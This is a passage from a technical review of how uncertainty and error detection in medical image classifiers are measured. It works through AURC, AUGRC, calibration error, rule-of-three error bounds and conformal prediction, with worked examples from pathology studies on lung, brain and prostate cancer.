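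A second version of AUPR treats the correct predictions, rather than the errors, as the ones to find. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls this version AUPR-Success and the other AUPR-Error. AUPR-Success is 0.96 on the ten slides, but a random order would score about 0.8 on a large test set. In the study by Shen and colleagues, a plain average of five models had an AUPR of 0.967 for kidney cancer but an error-ranking AUROC of only 0.641. Their AUPR appears to be the success version, on which even a random order would score high because the model was right on most slides.

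### The risk–coverage curve

In selective prediction, the model answers only the k most confident of n cases, so the coverage is k/n. The selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

R_k = (errors among the k most confident) / k

The last column of the table lists these values, and plotting them against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The risk is zero up to 60% coverage, 14% at 70% and 20% at 100%. Zero risk on six slides is weak evidence of a low error rate, because a model with a true error rate of 39% would still classify all six correctly about 5% of the time.

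The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ_k R_k = (1/7 + 1/8 + 2/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 0.069

Lower scores are better. With the same two errors, a random order would score 0.2 on average, and a perfect order, which puts the errors at ranks 9 and 10, would score 0.031.

Ties in confidence need a rule, because equally confident slides appear in a file in arbitrary order. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the risk expected if tied cases came in random order. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that storing a model's raw scores with too few digits creates accidental ties by rounding many high confidences to exactly 1. For one model on lymph-node patches, changing from 32-bit to 16-bit storage lowered the error-ranking AUROC from 0.96 to 0.89, although the predictions stayed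 almost the same.

### Calibration and probability scores

AUROC and AURC use only the order of the confidences. Calibration measures use their values. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. With bins 0.1 wide, all ten raw confidences fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1. Their average is 0.945 and the accuracy is 0.8, so the ECE is 0.145.

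The rescaled confidences in the table come from the formula 4 × raw − 2.98, which spreads them out without changing their order. They now fill four bins, if values on a boundary count in the upper bin:

| Average confidence | Accuracy | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.74 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.84 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.94 | 1.00 | 3 |

The ECE drops to 0.100. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence, which ECE does not distinguish. This model is therefore overconfident on its doubtful slides and underconfident on the others.

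A diagram can mislead if some bins contain only a few cases, as they do here. In *Calibratable Disambiguation Loss for Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) plot bags in such a diagram and shade each bar by the number of cases in it, which helps readers ignore the nearly empty bins.

Adaptive calibration error, like ECE, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it uses groups of equal size instead of bins of equal width. This avoids putting nearly all the cases in one bin, which often happens with confident models. Some versions also average over the classes. With five groups of two slides, the error is 0.187 for the raw confidences and 0.144 for the rescaled ones.

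The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) need no bins. With p_i for the tumour probability of slide i and y_i for its label (1 for tumour, 0 for none), they are:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

NLL = −(1/n) × Σ_i ln(probability the model gave to the true class of slide i)

With more than two classes, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all classes. For two classes, this sum is twice the value of the formula above.

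NLL is the cross-entropy loss from training, computed on test slides. Both scores have their best expected value when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and both penalize confident errors, but NLL has no upper limit. *ShiftGuard* therefore raises any probability below 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁵. Even so, one slide whose correct class has that minimum probability would add 3.5 to the average NLL of ten slides.

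The two sets of confidences compare as follows:

| Measure | Raw | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Error-ranking AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AURC | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| ECE, bins 0.1 wide | 0.145 | 0.100 |
| Adaptive calibration error, five groups | 0.187 | 0.144 |
| Brier score | 0.172 | 0.133 |
| NLL | 0.547 | 0.405 |

Rescaling improved every measure that depends on the confidence values and left the ranking measures unchanged. A hospital that refers the four slides with the lowest confidence would refer the same four before and after rescaling.

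Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that recalibration does not change selective prediction if it keeps predictions in the same order of confidence. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before the softmax, preserves this order when there are two classes but can change it when there are more. For example, raw scores of (2, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.79 and scores of (1, 0, −10) give 0.73, but after division by 2 the confidences are 0.58 and 0.62. The effect on selective prediction is usually small. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on photographs, temperature scaling clearly improved ECE but hardly changed the gap to a perfect ranking, while ensembles reduced that gap.

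### When a worse model gets a better score

Suppose a second model ranks the ten slides in the same order and makes the same two errors, but also gets the slide at rank 10 wrong. It is worse than the first model at full coverage and equal to it at every other coverage. Yet its error-ranking AUROC is 0.95 (20/21), compared with 0.81 for the first model, and its average precision is 0.92, compared with 0.5. Both scores are higher because the extra error is at the bottom of the list, where it is easy to detect.

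For this reason, *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) advises against comparing these areas between models. Each model makes its own errors, so each has a different test. OOD detection often avoids this problem because whether a slide is unfamiliar doesn't depend on the model. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) also warns that AUROC and AUPR can encourage researchers to make their models less accurate.

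*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) disputes that AUROC's possible bias towards inaccurate models matters in practice. Across 523 image classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and error-ranking AUROC was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. This is good evidence that there is no systematic bias, but a correlation near zero also means that a high AUROC does not indicate a low error rate.

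*SegWithU* (2026) reports that two methods had nearly equal error-ranking AUROCs on heart scans, at 0.983 and 0.981, even though the first outlined the heart far less accurately. Its overlap score was 0.66, compared with 0.91 for the second method, an ensemble. The first method's AURC was also three times as high as the ensemble's.

AURC has the opposite weakness, because it can be low just because the model is accurate, even if its confidence is unrelated to its errors. A model that is wrong on 2% of slides and assigns confidence at random has an expected AURC of 0.02, far lower than the 0.069 of the ten-slide model, whose confidence does help identify its errors.

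Subtracting the AURC of a perfect order was meant to remove the effect of accuracy:

e-AURC = AURC − AURC of the best possible order

In the ten-slide example, this "excess" AURC (e-AURC) depends on the model's absolute performance, although *Better than Average* (2026) still describes it as independent. With the third error, AURC correctly rises from 0.069 to 0.079, but e-AURC falls from 0.038 to 0.014, as if the model had improved.

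### Traps in calibration and patch scores

ECE can change greatly with the number of bins. With the rescaled confidences and equal numbers of slides in each bin, it is 0 with one bin, 0.10 with two, 0.144 with five and 0.28 with ten. With one bin, overconfidence on some slides cancels underconfidence on others. With ten, each bin holds a single slide, so its accuracy is either 0 or 1 and even a perfectly calibrated model would appear miscalibrated. Two ECE values are comparable only if they are computed with the same bins and similar numbers of cases.

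Patches add a more serious problem because nearly all are negative. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 patches on a slide contain tumour, and a model gives every patch a tumour probability of 0.001. It calls every patch normal with a confidence of 0.999 and is right 99.9% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score and AURC also look excellent, at about 0.001 each. But it misses all the tumour, and its error-ranking AUROC is 0.5 because it is equally confident in the patches it gets wrong and the ones it gets right.

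AUROC can also be misleading when a test pools patches from different slides. Suppose a model gives every patch on a clear slide a confidence of 0.9 and gets 10 of 1,000 wrong. On a blurred slide, it gives every patch 0.6 and gets 500 of 1,000 wrong. The pooled AUROC is 0.82, but computing AUROC separately for each slide gives 0.5. A pathologist could use the confidence scores to identify the blurred slide, but not to choose which of its patches to check.

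Averaging different measures can also hide a decline in one of them. If a new method raises the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar tissue from 0.70 to 0.90 but lowers the error-ranking AUROC from 0.81 to 0.71, the average rises from 0.755 to 0.805, even though the new method is worse at flagging its own mistakes. A hospital that uses it only on familiar tissue would be worse off.

### Failure detection as one task

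Jaeger and colleagues argue that research on misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective prediction and uncertainty estimation usually has the same goal of catching a classifier's mistakes in use. But the four fields use incompatible tests, each with its own measures and baselines, so researchers rarely compare methods across fields.

Jaeger and colleagues object most strongly to how researchers test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In the usual test, a method scores well by flagging unfamiliar images, even if the classifier gets them all right and reviewing them is wasted effort. They conclude that if the purpose is to catch errors, the test should measure how well the method flags the images the classifier gets wrong.

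Jaeger and colleagues also object to judging the confidence score apart from the classifier, because many methods change both. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict confidence, had achieved a better error-ranking AUROC than dropout on two datasets of small photographs. They reproduced that result, but dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and it scored better on AURC, which reflects both the errors a method prevents and those it detects. They therefore proposed AURC as the main measure for all four fields, with tests on several kinds of distribution shift.

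When methods from all four fields were compared on a common test, none consistently beat the plain maximum softmax probability. Several had looked better on their own field's tests, which is a strong argument for using a common one.

OOD detection remains useful even with a common test, because a laboratory may want to know that a slide comes from the wrong organ even if the model labels it correctly. Jaeger and colleagues accept that tests with entirely new classes need special treatment, and they leave out errors on familiar images in those tests. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) instead extends AURC to test sets that mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with one threshold for each of two scores. Its measure can never be worse than ordinary AURC because it uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage. A hospital may not achieve that result, because it has to choose its thresholds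 before it knows the answers.

### The case for generalised risk

Two years later, several of the same researchers, Jaeger among them, withdrew their support for AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, say that selective risk is fine for a single threshold but unsuitable for averaging over all of them. They propose to divide the accepted errors by all n slides instead of by the k accepted ones:

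generalised risk at k = (errors among the k most confident) / n

Selective risk is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, and generalised risk is the chance that an incoming slide produces an error that nobody reviews. At 70% coverage, the ten slides have a selective risk of 1/7 and a generalised risk of 1/10.

The area under this curve is AUGRC, and for plain right-or-wrong errors it follows directly from accuracy and the error-ranking AUROC:

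AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

For the ten slides, AUGRC is 0.1875 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.05, so 5% of slides would be unreviewed errors, averaged over all thresholds. Traub and colleagues also describe AUGRC as the probability that, of two random cases, either both are errors or one is an error with higher confidence than the other, which is correct. That probability is 0.10 here, but by their formula AUGRC is half of it.

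AURC and AUGRC differ in how much weight they give an error at each confidence rank. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) shows that, in a very large test set, an error has a weight of −ln(1 − G) in AURC and G in AUGRC, where G is the share of cases with lower confidence than the error. An error with higher confidence than 99% of cases therefore has a weight of 4.6 in AURC and 0.99 in AUGRC, while an error at the median confidence has weights of 0.69 and 0.5.

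Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure of whether uncertainty tracks errors. It should (1) reflect both accuracy and ranking, (2) improve if one of them improves while the other stays the same, (3) have an intuitive meaning as a ranking, (4) work with any confidence score, and (5) allow errors of different severity. By their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five. AURC fails requirements 2 and 3. The Brier score and NLL fail requirement 4 because they work only with a classifier's own probabilities, so they can't be used for attention scores or the evidential u.

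AURC can break the second requirement. For example, on 20 slides, model A makes three errors, at ranks 1, 19 and 20, while model B makes four, at ranks 11 to 14.

| | Accuracy | Error-ranking AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.85 | 0.667 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.108 | 0.080 |

Model A has better accuracy and ranking, but one error at rank 1 gives it a worse AURC than model B. Traub and colleagues found a real case of this on a set of small photographs. Many of the confident errors behind that result were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, where the model may not have been wrong. The same could easily happen with patches, since tumour outlines often include some normal tissue. The choice of measure also changed which three of 13 confidence scores ranked highest on five of six datasets.

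AURC's ranking of model B above model A is still right in some settings. Up to 50% coverage, model B makes no errors and model A always makes one, so a laboratory that would trust a model only with its clearest slides should choose model B. From 60% coverage onwards, model A is safer.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, keep e-AURC for a similar reason. They want confident errors to count heavily because those errors get past the filter at almost any threshold. They accept that e-AURC depends on accuracy and report both. In their data on Android apps, e-AURC and AUGRC ranked methods similarly (correlation 0.91), so the choice between them mattered less than in the work of Traub and colleagues. Medical studies from 2026, including *SegWithU* and the one by Shen and colleagues, still report AURC.

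Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, adopts AUGRC but points out two practical difficulties. The first is how to compute the area from a finite test set. For the ten slides, joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives 0.05, while averaging the ten values gives 0.06. The choice of method can reverse the result of a close comparison.

The other difficulty is that comparing models by AUGRC takes more labels than comparing them by accuracy. An expert can find which of two models is more accurate by labelling only the cases on which the models disagree. For AUGRC, the errors both models make also matter, because one model may be more confident about them. Choosing the best confidence score for ten trained image classifiers took between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels. Nobody has tested this on tissue patches, but the result suggests that labelling only the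 disputed patches would not be enough.

None of these standard measures distinguishes a missed cancer from a false alarm. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that any measure based only on the order of right and wrong answers has this limitation. AUGRC can take costs into account if its generalised risk adds up costs instead of counting errors. With the earlier costs of 100 for a missed cancer and 10 for a false alarm, this cost-weighted AUGRC is 3.65 if the missed cancer is at rank 7 and the false alarm at rank 9. Swapping the two errors lowers it to 1.85, because a threshold is then more likely to catch the missed cancer. Ordinary AUGRC is 0.05 in both cases.

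### Choosing a measure for a decision

A laboratory with fixed staff hours can use the share of errors caught at its planned workload instead of an average over all thresholds. If its pathologists can review three of the ten slides, they will check ranks 8 to 10 and catch one of the two errors. With time for four, they would catch both. Herzog and colleagues report a measure of this kind.

For the cost-based referral rule, calibration matters mainly near the threshold. If the threshold is 98% and answers with 99% confidence are right only 95% of the time, the rule accepts answers it should refer, even if the ECE across all cases is low.

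| Decision | Most useful measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a confidence score for a model that stays the same | Error-ranking AUROC, or average precision if errors are rare | Number of errors; for patches, results within each slide |
| Choose between whole systems, with no coverage fixed yet | AUGRC, with costs if errors differ in severity | Accuracy and AUROC separately |
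| Choose a system that will answer only its clearest cases | Selective risk at low coverages, or AURC | The most confident errors, checked for wrong labels |
| Decide how many cases the model may answer | Selective risk at that coverage, on slides that did not help set the threshold | Number of accepted cases |
| Plan a fixed amount of review | Share of errors caught at that workload | Share of reviewed cases that were wrong |
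| Apply a cost rule or show a percentage to a doctor | Reliability diagram, with calibration error near the threshold | Bins and cases per bin |
| Reject tissue of the wrong kind | AUROC for familiar against unfamiliar input | Error rate on the unfamiliar cases the model accepts |

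## Tests on whole slides: error ranking, referral and error guarantees

Every test slide has a label, so researchers can check slide-level confidence directly. The result still depends on how they divide the slides, when they set the confidence threshold and how many errors there are to count.

### A protocol for slide-level tests

The first step is to split the data by patient, so that all of a patient's slides stay in the same part. Shen and colleagues did this with a sarcoma collection of 597 slides from 251 patients. If they had split the slides at random, many test slides would have come from the same tumour as a training slide. The model would probably have made fewer errors and been more confident on those slides than on slides from new patients.

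The next step is to choose the confidence threshold before seeing the test results. For the ten slides in the previous section, anyone who knows the answers can put the threshold just below rank 6 and report 60% coverage with no errors, but the same threshold may do much worse on the next ten slides. Dolezal and colleagues criticise several earlier pathology studies for choosing thresholds by hand after seeing the uncertainties in the validation data.

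The fixed threshold then has to work on slides from institutions that supplied no training data, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. The results should include coverage (the share of slides the model classifies) as well as accuracy, because a model that is 99% accurate but classifies only 20% of slides saves much less work than one that is 98% accurate and classifies 80%.

The last step is to give an interval for the error rate. A good selective model makes few errors on the slides it accepts, so the observed rate can be far from the true one. If a model makes no errors on n accepted slides, the highest error rate that is still plausible is the one that would produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

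(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If there are no errors in 100 accepted slides, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The approximation is accurate for more than about 30 slides. The table gives the upper limits when there are a few errors.

| Errors among accepted slides | 100 slides | 300 slides | 1,000 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
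| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

In the earlier cost example, accepting a prediction made sense only if its chance of error was below 2%. A hospital would need about 150 accepted slides without an error to show that the average error rate is that low. Even then, slides just above the threshold could have a higher error rate.

These limits assume independent slides. Slides from the same patient may not be independent, so it is safer to count patients. For example, if each patient contributes three slides and the model is either right on all three or wrong on all three, 100 slides provide only about 33 independent observations, and the limit rises from 3% to about 9%.

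### Dropout and referral in lung cancer

Dolezal and colleagues followed most of this protocol in 2022. Their models distinguished two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which doctors treat differently. They trained the models on 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one per patient. The training patches came only from tumour regions that pathologists had outlined, which provided more information than slide labels alone. On the external test slides, the models used all the tissue.

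The network ran 30 times on each patch with dropout switched on. The average output was the patch's prediction and the standard deviation was its uncertainty. Dolezal and colleagues then looked for the threshold that best separated wrong patch predictions from right ones, as measured by the Youden index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here, sensitivity is the share of wrong predictions above the uncertainty threshold, and specificity is the share of right predictions below it. The method discarded the patches above the threshold and averaged the rest to get a prediction and an uncertainty for the slide. A second threshold, chosen in the same way, divided the slides into high-confidence and low-confidence groups.

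To keep the validation data out of this choice, they divided each training set into five parts and found both thresholds on each part in turn, using a model trained on the other four. They then used the lowest of the five patch thresholds and the highest of the five slide thresholds.

This procedure has two weaknesses. The slide's uncertainty does not reflect the discarded patches, so a slide with ten clear patches and 1,000 doubtful ones can look as certain as a slide that is clear throughout. The Youden index also does not account for how much worse an error is than a review, and a hospital that considers an error 50 times as bad would probably want a stricter threshold.

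The external test slides came from the Mayo Clinic and the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), which collects slides from many institutions. The accuracies in the table are for models trained on all 941 slides, while coverage is given as a range across models trained on different numbers of slides.

| Test set | Patients | Accuracy of ordinary model, all patients | Accuracy of dropout model, high confidence only | Coverage |
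|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTAC | 416 | 85.3% | 97.5% | 66–100% |
| Mayo Clinic | 186 | 94.1% | 100% | 71–95% |

The perfect score at the Mayo Clinic doesn't rule out a true error rate of around 2%, by the rule of three, because the model accepted only between 132 and 176 patients (71% to 95% coverage). The uncertainty is larger for squamous cancer, which only 40 of the patients had. Even if the model accepted all 40, its true error rate on such patients could still be about 7%.

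Dolezal and colleagues say that roughly a quarter of the predictions for CPTAC were low-confidence. If the model accepted three-quarters of the 416 patients, an accuracy of 97.5% means about eight errors. The true error rate could be as high as 4.6%, which is still far below the ordinary model's 14.7%. Some of the eight may not be real errors, since the CPTAC squamous collection had no diagnoses for individual slides and every slide was labelled "squamous".

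The comparison shows that the referral system worked, but not that it needed dropout. The ordinary model had to classify every case, while the dropout model could refer the hard ones. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary model refer the same number of patients, based on its own softmax confidence.

To test ambiguity directly, Dolezal and colleagues also generated artificial slides halfway between the two cancers, gave them random labels, and added them to the training and validation data. When these made up half the data, the ordinary model's AUROC for telling the cancers apart fell from 0.94 to 0.81, but in the high-confidence group it stayed at about 0.95 or above. The dropout models accepted at most 0.8% of the artificial slides and between 71% and 93% of the real ones. This is good evidence that the score detects ambiguity that affects every patch on a slide. Real slides usually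 mix clear and unclear areas, so they are a harder test.

The method did not help when one cancer type was ten times as common as the other. The largest such experiment had only 26 slides of the rarer type, so the cause could be the imbalance or the small number of examples. The result matters for screening, where healthy slides usually far outnumber those with cancer.

### Disagreement among five foundation models

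CALIFUSE, which derives confidence from the agreement between classifiers built on different foundation models, has a broader set of slide-level results. Each table cell gives the results for the best single model, the plain average of the five models, and CALIFUSE, in that order.

| Task | Classes | Slides | Error-ranking AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative breast cancer | 2 | 721 | 0.641 / 0.537 / 0.734 | 0.098 / 0.089 / 0.059 |
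| Bladder cancer growth pattern | 2 | 452 | 0.559 / 0.483 / 0.584 | 0.210 / 0.166 / 0.084 |
| Kidney cancer type | 3 | 920 | 0.677 / 0.641 / 0.851 | 0.050 / 0.034 / 0.042 |
| Glioma molecular type | 4 | 1,572 | 0.707 / 0.706 / 0.823 | 0.155 / 0.129 / 0.072 |
| Sarcoma type | 6 | 597 | 0.586 / 0.525 / 0.665 | 0.344 / 0.335 / 0.175 |
| Brain tumour, broad category | 11 | 2,319 | 0.807 / 0.746 / 0.882 | 0.038 / 0.036 / 0.035 |
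| Brain tumour, exact type | 30 | 2,319 | 0.651 / 0.587 / 0.778 | 0.209 / 0.190 / 0.076 |

The "best single model" is a demanding baseline because Shen and colleagues picked it separately for each measure after seeing the test results, which a hospital could not do. CALIFUSE still raised the error-ranking AUROC for the 30 brain tumour types from 0.651 to 0.778 and lowered the calibration error from 0.209 to 0.076. With three foundation models instead of five, the figures were 0.758 and 0.072, so three models gave most of the benefit.

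The improvement came from better confidence scores rather than more accurate diagnoses. On the 30-type task, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) was 0.753 for CALIFUSE and 0.752 for the plain average.

Plain averaging tended to be underconfident. Its accuracy was higher than its confidence in nearly every bin of the reliability diagrams for glioma, sarcoma and the 11 broad brain tumour categories. Shen and colleagues explain that averaging understates confidence when the models disagree. But their plain average also averages the five classifiers' confidence scores instead of computing confidence from the averaged probabilities. A stronger baseline would use the entropy of the averaged probabilities, since CALIFUSE uses entropy. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from measuring disagreement.

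The kidney result, where plain averaging was better calibrated, is probably not a real exception, because the difference of 0.008 is smaller than the variation between test folds and reverses with three or four foundation models. The bladder result is more worrying because CALIFUSE more than halved the calibration error, but its error-ranking AUROC was only 0.584. A pathologist who reviewed the slides with the least confident predictions would therefore find few more errors than by reviewing slides at random.

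The two brain tumour tasks use the same 2,319 slides and a single split into training and test data. The 11 categories are groups of the 30 types, so the two results are not independent. Shen and colleagues do not report how results vary between splits for either task, and the largest improvement in calibration error comes from one of these two tasks.

The study also omits two steps of the protocol. No task tests a fixed model on a separate collection, and in the five other tasks the training and test slides all come from TCGA. The study doesn't report accuracy at a fixed threshold either, only measures that summarise all thresholds or use none. A hospital could conclude from these results that CALIFUSE ranks errors better, but it couldn't tell how many slides it would have to refer.

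### Ambiguous labels and survival times

Sometimes even the slide or image label is uncertain. Tang and colleagues studied bags labelled with a short list of candidates, such as "tumour or stroma", where only one is correct. Their medical data were 7,000 colorectal tissue images, not whole slides. Each image had up to 25 patches and an average of two candidate labels from trained crowd workers.

Earlier methods for such data were badly underconfident. Adding a new loss to one of them gave the best calibration on the images with 25 patches, lowering its calibration error from 0.416 to 0.083. Accuracy rose only from 68.7% to 69.8%. The new loss multiplies the old one by one minus the margin between the most likely candidate and its strongest competitor. A wider margin lowers the loss, so training pushes the model towards a single label. The push towards higher confidence weakens once the margin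 is wide.

If the old method was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence would equal its accuracy minus its calibration error, which is about 0.26 with 9 patches, 0.26 with 16 and 0.27 with 25. Its confidence would then have barely changed as its accuracy rose from 59% to 69%. A laboratory with a few hundred images of known type could probably correct much of this underconfidence by rescaling the probabilities.

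The new loss also seems to improve ranking, where rescaling would help less. Among the 10% or 20% of images with the highest confidence, the new models were markedly more accurate than the old one. The main limitation is that Tang and colleagues split the images at random ten times, so if several came from one patient, some would be in both the training and test sets.

Survival prediction needs a different kind of test because the model predicts a length of time. Xing, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested *DPsurv*, which predicts an interval for each patient's survival time from tissue slides, on 2,885 patients with five types of cancer. If the 90% intervals are reliable, they should contain the actual survival time for 90% of patients.

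DPsurv produces a narrower interval that reflects only the spread in the data and a wider one that also allows for a lack of evidence. The narrower intervals tended to contain the true survival time less often than the target. The wider ones contained it at close to the target rate, usually slightly above it.

This test counts only patients who died during follow-up, because the survival time of the others is unknown. Those who died tend to be the patients with the shortest survival, so a model that predicts times that are too short for everyone could still do well.

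A second measure, the integrated Brier score, includes the other patients. It compares predicted survival probabilities with what happened over time, and lower is better. DPsurv averaged 0.310, compared with 0.542 for the strongest competing method that estimates uncertainty. But giving every patient a 50% chance of survival at every time would score about 0.25. DPsurv was clearly better than that only for breast cancer, so Xing and colleagues are too generous in describing it as "well-calibrated".

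The Brier score also depends heavily on the setting that controls how much weight the model gives its lower estimate of survival. Raising this setting from 0.1 to 0.9 improved the score for kidney cancer from 0.440 to 0.162, with little effect on how well the model ranked patients by risk.

Another concern is how DPsurv handles conflicting evidence. It compares each kind of tissue with learned examples and combines the examples' predictions. In a worked example, one learned example predicts a log survival time of 2 with a variance of 1, and another predicts 7 with a variance of 4. The combined prediction is 3.25 with a variance of only 0.81. By the same formulas, the variance and the measure of evidence would be identical if both had predicted 2. Strong disagreement therefore does not widen the interval at this step, although disagreement between different kinds of tissue can still widen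 it later.

### Conformal prediction step by step

The methods so far produce a score, and tests then measure how good it is. Conformal prediction instead starts from an error rate that the user chooses and returns a set of possible labels. For a cancer slide test, the set can contain "cancer", "benign", both or neither. If it contains both or neither, the slide goes to a pathologist.

The guarantee is that the set C(x) for a new slide x contains the true label Y with at least the chosen probability:

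P(Y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls this the coverage guarantee. Coverage here means how often the prediction sets contain the correct label, not the share of cases the model answers.

A common version works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and set aside some labelled slides for calibration.
2. Give each calibration slide a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to its true label. A high score means the model found the true label surprising.
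3. For a new slide, try each possible label and compute the score it would have if that label were true.
4. Compare this score with those of the n calibration slides that have the same label: p-value = (number with a score at least as high + 1) / (n + 1).
5. Keep the label if its p-value is above α.

Suppose there are 99 calibration slides of each kind, α is 0.05, and the model gives a new slide a cancer probability of 0.30. The score for "cancer" is 0.70. Seven of the 99 cancer slides scored at least that high, so the p-value is 8/100, or 0.08, and "cancer" is kept because this is above α. The score for "benign" is 0.30, and only two of the benign slides scored at least that high, so the p-value is 0.03 and "benign" is rejected. The answer is therefore "cancer", even though the model gave it the lower probability, because benign slides rarely get a cancer probability as high as 0.30.

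If a new cancer slide is exchangeable with the 99 calibration slides, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to have any rank. It is among the five highest 5% of the time, and the method wrongly drops "cancer" only in those cases. This proof holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, but a poor model produces more sets with both labels.

### The guarantee on prostate biopsies

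Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test in pathology, reported in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. Their system classified patches of prostate biopsies and combined the results into a diagnosis for each biopsy. They calibrated it on 837 biopsies from 123 men and tested it on 794 biopsies from 123 other men, using the same laboratory and scanners for both sets.

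Without conformal prediction, the system made 14 errors, including ten missed cancers. With conformal prediction at a 99.9% confidence level, it made one error, a missed cancer, and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for review.

Olsson and colleagues report this as an error rate of 0.1%, or one in 794. But the 794 include the 175 flagged biopsies, whose sets contained both labels and so could not be wrong. A laboratory that wants to skip reviewing benign biopsies needs to know how many of those labelled only "benign" contain cancer. The system gave 316 biopsies that label alone, and one of them contained cancer. The observed rate is 0.3%, and the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

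The calibration set was also too small for a 99.9% guarantee. It contained 366 cancer biopsies, so the lowest p-value the formula above can give is 1/367, or 0.27%. With that formula, the method could never rule out cancer at α = 0.1%. But Olsson and colleagues describe the p-value as the proportion of calibration cases that are more extreme, without the formula's added 1, so it can be zero. The method then rules out cancer whenever no calibration cancer is more extreme than the new case. For a new cancer exchangeable with the calibration cancers, this has a probability of 1/367, so the real guarantee for cancers is about 99.7%. The method missed one of 354 cancers, which fits that figure well.

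Even this figure depends on the assumption that individual biopsies are exchangeable. Biopsies from the same man tend to resemble each other, so the calibration set contains less information than 837 independent cases would.

In cancer grading, which has five possible grades, raising the confidence level from 67% to 80% reduced the share of sets that missed the expert's grade from 28% to 18%. It also reduced the share of biopsies given only the correct grade from 49% to 37%. Both error rates were within the chosen limits of 33% and 20%.

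The system's results on rare kinds of prostate tissue are a good reason to report coverage. Among 179 such biopsies, conformal prediction reduced the errors from 44 to 3 by flagging 143. None of the 108 benign biopsies in this set that can look like cancer received "benign" as its only label, although the system without conformal prediction had classified 74 of them correctly. Conformal prediction identified these cases as difficult but saved no work on them.

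### Limits of the guarantee

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, object to using single-label sets to select reliable answers, citing the prostate study as an example. The guarantee applies to all sets together, not to single-label sets alone. With two classes and a 90% guarantee, a method could return both labels for 90% of slides and a single wrong label for the other 10%. The guarantee would hold even though every single-label set was wrong.

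This is an extreme case, but single-label sets are usually more accurate than average. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that this higher accuracy comes from the model's own confidence, which could select the same kind of cases without conformal prediction. In the prostate study, too, the scores come directly from the predicted probabilities. Conformal prediction set a threshold for each class but added no information about which biopsies were difficult.

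Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a method that instead guarantees the accuracy of the accepted answers. It uses labelled calibration cases to choose a confidence threshold above which the error rate is, with high probability, below a set limit. The number of cases needed roughly follows the rule of three, so to guarantee an error rate below 1%, a laboratory needs about 300 accepted calibration slides with no errors. It needs more if it tries several thresholds, because one of them could pass by luck.

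The calibration cases also have to resemble the new ones. Mehrtens and colleagues trained on tissue patches from three centres in the CAMELYON17 collection, where experts had outlined the tumours. The conformal guarantee held for new patches from those centres but failed for patches from two new centres. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled patches from the new centres restored it. Olsson and colleagues likewise found more errors than the chosen rate allowed when the scanner or laboratory changed.

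A change in how common each diagnosis is can break the guarantee even if the images look the same. Suppose the sets contain the true label for 97% of benign slides and 83% of cancer slides. With equal numbers of each, the average is 90%. In a clinic where 80% of slides show cancer, the average falls to about 86%. Calibrating each class separately, as Olsson and colleagues did, prevents this but requires enough calibration slides of every class, which are hard to get for rare cancers.

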